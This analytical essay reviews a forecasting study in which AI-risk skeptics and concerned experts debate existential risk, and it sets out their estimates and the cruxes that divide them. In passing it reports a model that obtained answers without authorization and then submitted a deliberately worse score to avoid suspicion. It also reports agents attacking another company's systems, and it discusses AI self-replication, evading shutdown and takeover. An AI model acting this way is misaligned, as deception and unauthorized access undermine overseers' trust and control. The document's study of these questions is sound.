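- Deception is costly too. Dean thought it would take up resources and make a system less capable, and that people would catch any system below superhuman level that tried it.

All of these objections reflected a more general complaint that the concerned group had shown that disaster was possible but not that it was likely. Blake agreed that instrumental convergence posed a plausible real-world risk, but saw no observations or agreed mathematical model that could be used to estimate its probability.

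The concerned group's best reply was to the point about indifference. They argued that an AI that cares nothing for people could still kill them if they were in its way. Xander said that AI could use the atoms on the Earth's surface for something else, and the moderator imagined an AI cooling the planet to suit its data centers. Flint answered that nearly all the universe's resources are elsewhere, so an AI in a hurry should leave. Xander responded that an AI would have the fewest resources at the start of its expansion, so the Earth would be most valuable to it then. This is a good argument about an AI that wants to expand, but it doesn't apply to one that needs only a few solar panels.

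Counting harmful goals is a poor way to estimate the risk because a harmless-sounding goal can have harmful consequences, and because the count leaves out how an AI gets its goals. Højmark and colleagues expect training to favor seeking the grader's approval because this earns high scores in many different environments. In their argument about human data, the skeptics also assume that training selects some goals over others. The risk depends on which goals training tends to produce, and in 2023 neither side had much evidence about that.

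Højmark and colleagues recount a case from Anthropic's documentation of its Claude Mythos model that adds a little to the evidence about deception. The model obtained the correct answers without authorization, then submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". If Dean meant that the drawbacks of deception would deter such attempts, Dean was wrong. Anthropic did detect this one, as Dean would have expected, but nobody knows how many others it missed.

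The forecasts suggest that views about AI's goals explain only part of the disagreement. Gus put the probability that a superintelligent AI would seek human extinction at 15%, and guessed that a few other skeptics would find this high. But Gus put the overall risk at 0.5%. Gus must therefore have given at most about a 3% chance to everything else this route to catastrophe requires, including such an AI arriving before 2100 and people failing to stop it.

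### One dangerous system among many cautious ones

Stella expected that even if most developers built AI with limited goals, someone would eventually give a highly intelligent system an unlimited goal. Cautious systems could protect people only by preventing that system from being built or by stopping it afterwards. But if cautious systems are safe because of strict limits on what they can do, they may be too limited to stop a system without those limits. Stella concluded that constraints and guardrails do not address the core problem.

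This assumes that the dangerous system is more capable than everything opposing it. James imagined a defense in which some AIs search for misaligned AIs and others check on the searchers. Stella gave a similar objection when asked for the skeptics' best arguments. If AI improves smoothly, a misaligned system will emerge among many others of nearly equal ability, and these may prefer to uphold the existing economy and political order. Even a superintelligence might then be unable to break into military computers.

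Having many capable systems can thus be a danger or a protection. Vincent worried that models would spread quickly to less responsible actors, and that companies would be under pressure to let AI act with less human supervision. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) uses language models to help analyze a podcast interview in which Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about the spread of AI. LeCun argues that breakthroughs will spread so quickly that nobody can gain a lasting advantage, and that countermeasures will emerge as they have for earlier technologies. Who is right depends partly on whether attacking is easier than defending. If one careless user can release a disease faster than a thousand careful ones can produce a vaccine, a larger number of capable systems increases the danger.

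### Competition and society's response

Riley explained why companies might take risks that they regard as serious. A successful company keeps much of the profit from powerful AI, but everyone bears the risk of catastrophe. If ten companies each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is 9.6%. A company that drops out gives up its chance of enormous wealth and reduces the total only to 8.6%. Each may therefore prefer to continue, even if all ten would be better off stopping together.

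Zoe thought governments would face the same problem, because cutting-edge AI could become a strategic advantage. Riley doubted governments would overcome it, citing the spread of nuclear weapons, several near misses with nuclear war, and weak action on climate change. Riley also noted that regulation usually comes years after the first problems appear.

These precedents only partly support Riley's argument. Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons have had some effect, as Riley acknowledged, and the near misses did not become wars. A skeptic could fairly say that the response, though flawed, has been good enough so far. The concerned group would answer that with AI, a single failure might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

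James compared society to an immune system. He argued that people will react if an AI does something bad, so the incident alone is no reason to raise the forecast for something worse. Governments' reaction to ChatGPT and GPT-4 had made Kim more confident that they would regulate AI. In a call with Zoe, a moderator described governments as "very risk averse" and gave the example of regulators slowing down self-driving cars.

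James also described a "warning paradox", in which the researchers' high estimates of the risk made James more confident that they would work hard to reduce it. This partly explained James's own low estimate. James admitted that it was perhaps unwise to be more confident of progress than the people doing the research. The paradox is a good reason not to treat warnings as fixed predictions, but it can justify a very low estimate only if the warnings lead to measures that work. Society would also have to survive any early failures in order to learn from them.

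Events in 2026 have provided evidence for both sides. In February, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause development. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, later cited this decision in a statement criticizing the company. Whatever Anthropic's reasons, the decision is what one would expect if Riley's argument is right, because a company that pauses alone bears the whole burden while its competitors continue.

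But in July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, that asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, after OpenAI agents attacked another company's systems during a test. In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, testing, audits, and outside evaluators working inside AI companies. The legislation would also limit how fast AI could improve itself and control the overall pace of development.

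This is the kind of reaction James and Kim expected, and it came before any catastrophe. The same essays support Riley too. Amodei calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real", though he believes competition over safety can counteract it. He rejects a complete pause, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Anthropic has voluntarily begun to admit outside evaluators, but Amodei says coordinating the pace between companies raises legal difficulties and will require government support.

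That support has been slow to arrive. In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported that the November proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reported that US legislation had largely stalled, though it might move once Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027.

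The skeptics were right that alarm would grow as AI became more powerful, but the response so far has mostly been proposals and voluntary steps. In September Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a group of misaligned agents might be able to take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers, causing perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That period begins in March 2027, two months after the new Congress takes office. People could probably recover from an attack like this, and James would expect it to provoke a much stronger response.

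## How far the estimates moved, and what would move them

Eight weeks of argument changed the two groups' estimates of the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 only a little.

| | Opening | Closing |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Concerned range | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Skeptic median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Skeptic mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Skeptic range | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |

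Rosenberg and colleagues report a closing figure of 23.8% for the concerned group, but the individual forecasts they list average 23.4%. The skeptics' lowest opening forecast was a typing mistake, which the forecaster corrected to one in a million.

The gap between the two groups' medians shrank by a fifth, from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points, and nearly all of the movement came from the concerned side. In odds (the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't), the concerned group's median fell from about 333 times the skeptics' to about 208 times. On a logarithmic scale, that gap shrank by only 8%. Percentage points are the better measure for deciding how much effort the risk deserves, but odds show how much persuading remains. To get from 0.12% to 20%, a skeptic would still need evidence about 208 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in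 a safe one.

### Who moved, and why

Six of the eleven concerned participants lowered their estimates, and none raised them.

| Opening | Closing | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 55% | More weight on AI taking over without causing extinction |
| 60% | 30% | Growing public and political awareness of the risk |
| 25% | 20% | Relevant people took the risk more seriously than expected |
| 22.9% | 17.5% | Other species fared less badly after humans arose than expected |
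| 21% | 18% | Had not previously taken regulation into account |
| 4% | 2.4% | None |

The median fell from 25% to 20% because one participant, who held the middle position in the group at both the start and the end, lowered their forecast. That participant credited the outside world's reactions to AI risk. GPT-4 had just come out, and regulators and the public were beginning to respond. The group's forecasts fell by a total of 55 percentage points, and 38 of those came from this participant and two others who also cited society's response. One of the two, who dropped from 60% to 30%, mentioned a public statement by leading figures in AI. The other, who dropped from 21% to 18%, had been "thinking a bit more deeply about AI regulation", which the project may have prompted.

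The ten-point fall from 65% shows that the participant had become less sure that losing control to AI would end in extinction, but not that they had become less afraid of losing control. The update about other species came from checking a base rate, so it is closer to a success for the skeptics' way of reasoning.

Among the skeptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, one made no change and one only corrected the typing mistake. The biggest rise in percentage points was from 0.4% to 1.1%. This participant had come to worry that conflict might arise during a period when AI systems exert more and more control over people but are not yet clearly superior. Another had told an opponent during a call that there was perhaps a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change their forecast, almost certainly upward. The participant then realized that this meant the forecast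 was already too low, and raised it.

Some of the skeptics' estimates went both up and down. The most worried skeptic gave more weight to instrumental convergence after discussing it, but still dropped from 3% to 2% because new restrictions on open-source work seemed likely to make AI stagnate. AI has not stagnated since. Another skeptic doubled their forecast at one point because most people's were higher, but ended at 0.02%, down from 0.1%. The skeptics' median rose, but their mean fell because the cuts to the highest estimates were large in percentage points.

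The debate changed some minds, but not all in the same direction, and much of the change in the concerned group's estimates had other causes. FRI had no comparison group of people who followed the news for the same two months without debating anyone. In 2025, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published a version of the study, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in the journal *Risk Analysis*. Its subtitle mentions only the "limits" of adversarial collaboration, while the original subtitle referred to its "potential and pitfalls".

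The participants had little new evidence to share, which was one limit on the collaboration. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, one scholar described joint studies that showed when each side's intuition holds. Nobody could run an equivalent study of the year 2100, so FRI instead asked what evidence might arrive by 2030.

### How the researchers scored a crux

A useful crux has to have a real chance of going either way, and the answer has to matter. FRI combined these requirements in a measure called value of information, the expected change in one person's forecast when that person learns the answer. If C is the crux and U is existential catastrophe by 2100,

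value of information = P(C) × KL(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) × KL(P(U|not C), P(U)).

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability is from another:

KL(p, q) = p × log₁₀(p/q) + (1 − p) × log₁₀((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The researchers chose a logarithmic measure because they thought a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often means more than one from 15% to 18%. In their example, an imaginary forecaster called Alice puts the risk at 20% and gives a crux a 35% chance. Her estimate would rise to 28% after a "yes" and fall to 15.7% after a "no". The value of information is then

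0.35 × 0.00797 + 0.65 × 0.00266 ≈ 0.0045.

The crux gives Alice about 2% of the most she could learn. That maximum is 0.217, the value she would get if an infallible oracle told her whether AI would cause a catastrophe. The maximum is much lower for someone who is already nearly certain, because they expect the oracle to confirm what they think. It is 0.244 for someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% and 0.0034 for someone who puts it at 0.1%.

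FRI's other measure, value of discrimination, is the expected reduction in the disagreement between two people. It defines disagreement between forecasts p and q in a way that works out as

D(p, q) = (p − q) × log₁₀(odds of p ÷ odds of q).

The value of discrimination is D today minus the average D after the answer arrives. It is positive if the two people should end up closer together and negative if they should end up further apart. To calculate the average, the researchers needed a single probability for the crux, so they took the geometric mean of the two people's odds.

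### The ARC Evals question

The question expected to produce the most convergence was whether METR (formerly ARC Evals) or a similar body will conclude by the end of 2030 that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown. FRI compared all 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant. One of two versions of this question was the best crux resolving by 2030 for 49 of the pairs. The next most common, about an AI writing and releasing better AI software without being asked, was best for only seven.

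Blake and Yael were the pair in the middle of the ranking.

| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake gave a "yes" a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%, which makes the combined probability 22.2%. The expected disagreement then falls from 0.493 to 0.466 on the logarithmic measure, or by 5.35%. Rosenberg and colleagues also describe this as a drop from 22.7 to 21.48 percentage points, but that applies a logarithmic reduction to an ordinary gap. Averaging the gaps themselves gives

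0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points, a reduction of about 4.6%.

On average, the answer to the best near-term question would leave about 95% of this pair's disagreement in place. A "yes" would widen the gap in percentage points, because it would raise Yael's risk estimate and hardly change Blake's. The gap would narrow on average only because a "no" is more likely and would lower Yael's estimate.

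Even this small convergence happens only if Yael is too pessimistic about 2030. People with consistent forecasts can't expect their own estimate to fall on average, because then they should already have lowered it. The expected gap stays at 22.7 points if Yael's 31.5% chance of a "yes" is right, and shrinks to 20.9 if Blake's 15% is right. The effect is larger for Flint, a skeptic who gave a "yes" a 1% chance, and Riley, who gave it 55%. The question would remove 23% of their disagreement on the logarithmic measure, mostly because one of them is badly wrong about the next few years.

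The pattern is similar for the groups as a whole. If the answer is "no", the median concerned estimate falls only to 22.8%. If it is "yes", the median skeptic estimate rises tenfold to 1%, but the median skeptic gave a "yes" a 1% chance. If the concerned group's probabilities are used instead, the median skeptic would learn more than 100 times as much from the question as skeptics expected to.

Participants also disagreed about what a "yes" would mean. Kim would go from 0.02% to 5%, because "an AGI virus is an incredibly scary thing" and a single mistake might release one. James, another skeptic, thought the abilities might be weak and that discovering them would lead people to strengthen guardrails. Three concerned participants would become less worried. Ume's estimate would fall from 60% to 3%, because Ume thought a hostile system clever enough to have these abilities would hide them, so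 one that displayed them openly would probably be aligned. This argument has a weakness, which Ume partly acknowledged, in that a hostile system might be capable enough to pass the test but not clever enough to hide its abilities.

Several participants doubted that the answer would reflect the real danger. Blake noted that evaluators might push a model into behavior it would never show unprompted, and Eve thought safety organizations had strong incentives to announce that the conditions had technically been met. Zoe and Stella, who were in the concerned group, thought evading shutdown was the hardest of the abilities. Zoe pointed out that an AI copying itself across rented cloud computers would leave logs that people could follow.

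FRI's requirement that a model could "successfully resist attempts" to shut it down outside a controlled environment is open to interpretation. One reader of the study's summary asked whether an AI would qualify by renting servers from several companies and restarting its copies whenever someone deleted one, or whether it would have to break into secured computing centers, which is much harder. The evaluators use their own standards to decide what counts as effective. If they disagree, a panel tries to establish what most of them believe.

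This matters for judging events like the one in July 2026, when OpenAI agents attacked another company's systems during a test. The attack is relevant to whether AI can acquire resources, but it does not settle the question, because a "yes" also requires an evaluator to conclude that a model can make workable plans to replicate itself and can resist shutdown. Still, the attack makes the skeptics' median of 1% look low, because an AI that can break into other people's computers has one of the skills Zoe thought it would need to find somewhere to run unnoticed.

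### Whose evidence counts

The concerned group cared most about alignment and the people who study it. An agreed solution to alignment would remove most of the group's worry. It would not change the skeptics' median estimate, although seven of the ten skeptics who answered would lower their estimates at least slightly.

Each group's most informative question about the years to 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. FRI asked whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say by 2030 that their estimate of the risk had halved. The concerned group's median would be 6% if they did and 32% if they didn't, while the skeptics' median would be 0.10% in both cases. Gus explained that these researchers "seem to think very differently to me", so a change in their views would matter only if the reason for it was convincing.

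For the skeptics, the equivalent question was whether the median superforecaster from the 2022 tournament would put the risk at 5% or more in 2030. The skeptics' median would be 1% if so and 0.02% if not. The concerned group's median would also move, to 28% if so and 17% if not, so they gave more weight to superforecasters' views than the skeptics gave to those of alignment researchers.

Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that participants meant they would simply follow their peers. If people whose reasoning you trust have changed their minds, something new has probably come to light. Using other people's opinions this way is sensible, but here it tends to preserve the disagreement. The question of whether alignment researchers change their minds would widen the gap between the groups more than any other question. For Riley and Claire, the middle pair on this question, the expected gap would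 grow from 30 points to about 33, because Riley would become more worried if the researchers did not change their minds and Claire would not react.

The skeptics' other leading questions were about visible dangers, such as technology capable of killing everyone or an AI swinging an election on its own initiative. They wanted to see such dangers demonstrated, but thought this was unlikely to happen soon. In both groups, the median person's estimate would not change with the answers to some popular questions, such as whether US economic growth averages at least 4% a year until 2030 or whether the government requires testing before companies deploy AI.

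Ten of the 22 participants would be more worried if the 15% jump in world GDP happened by 2070, eight would be less worried, and four would not change their estimates. The concerned group's median probability for the jump was 43% and the skeptics' was 2%. Every skeptic's forecast was lower than every concerned participant's.

Vincent and Stella, both concerned experts, would move their estimates in opposite directions. Vincent's would be 60% after such growth and 14% without it, since AI that could transform the economy would have a lot in common with AI that could end the world. Stella's would be 1% after such growth and 20% without it. Stella had noticed that the question excludes production by AI outside human control, so a "yes" would mean that people had kept very powerful systems under control. Their disagreement is partly about the question's wording, and asking separately about the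 size of the economy and who controls it might bring them closer.

### How far to trust the conditional forecasts

With eleven people in each group, chance affects which questions look important. FRI tested this by repeatedly drawing new groups of eleven from the original participants, allowing the same person to appear more than once. The alignment researchers question stayed near the top for the concerned group. For the skeptics, the superforecaster question ranked above each competing question in about 75% of the samples, but the order of many less informative questions was mostly due to chance.

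According to *adversarial-collab*, the data and code published by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), participants changed their overall estimates during the study, so one person's starting figure can differ from crux to crux. FRI also did not ask how participants' estimates would change if several cruxes came true together. A 5% reduction from one question and a 3% reduction from another can't simply be added, because an AI that can evade shutdown is also more likely to be able to improve its own software.

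There is little evidence that anyone makes accurate conditional forecasts, even about their own opinions. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that concerned participants often expected particular policies to make little difference, yet several cut their estimates during the project because of policymakers' attention to AI. This is less of a contradiction than it seems, because the concerned group did expect several policies together to matter. When participants spent an hour on whether the US would adopt at least five of twelve proposed policies, the concerned group's median estimate was 18% if it did and 28% if it didn't.

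More time for thought also changed the answers to the "warning shots" question, about whether AI would cause two disasters of increasing size by 2030. If the disasters happened, the concerned group's median estimate was 37% in the ten-minute version, well above their usual figure, and 17% in the hour-long version, below it. One participant said 90% and another 6%. Perhaps some were thinking of how dangerous such an AI would have to be, and others of how strongly people would react.

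The skeptics' median moved the opposite way, from 0.32% in the short version to 1.3% in the long one. In a world where both disasters had happened, the concerned group's median odds would therefore be about 16 times the skeptics', compared with 208 times at the end of the study. But the median skeptic put the chance of reaching that world by 2030 at only 0.25%, and the median concerned participant at 5%.
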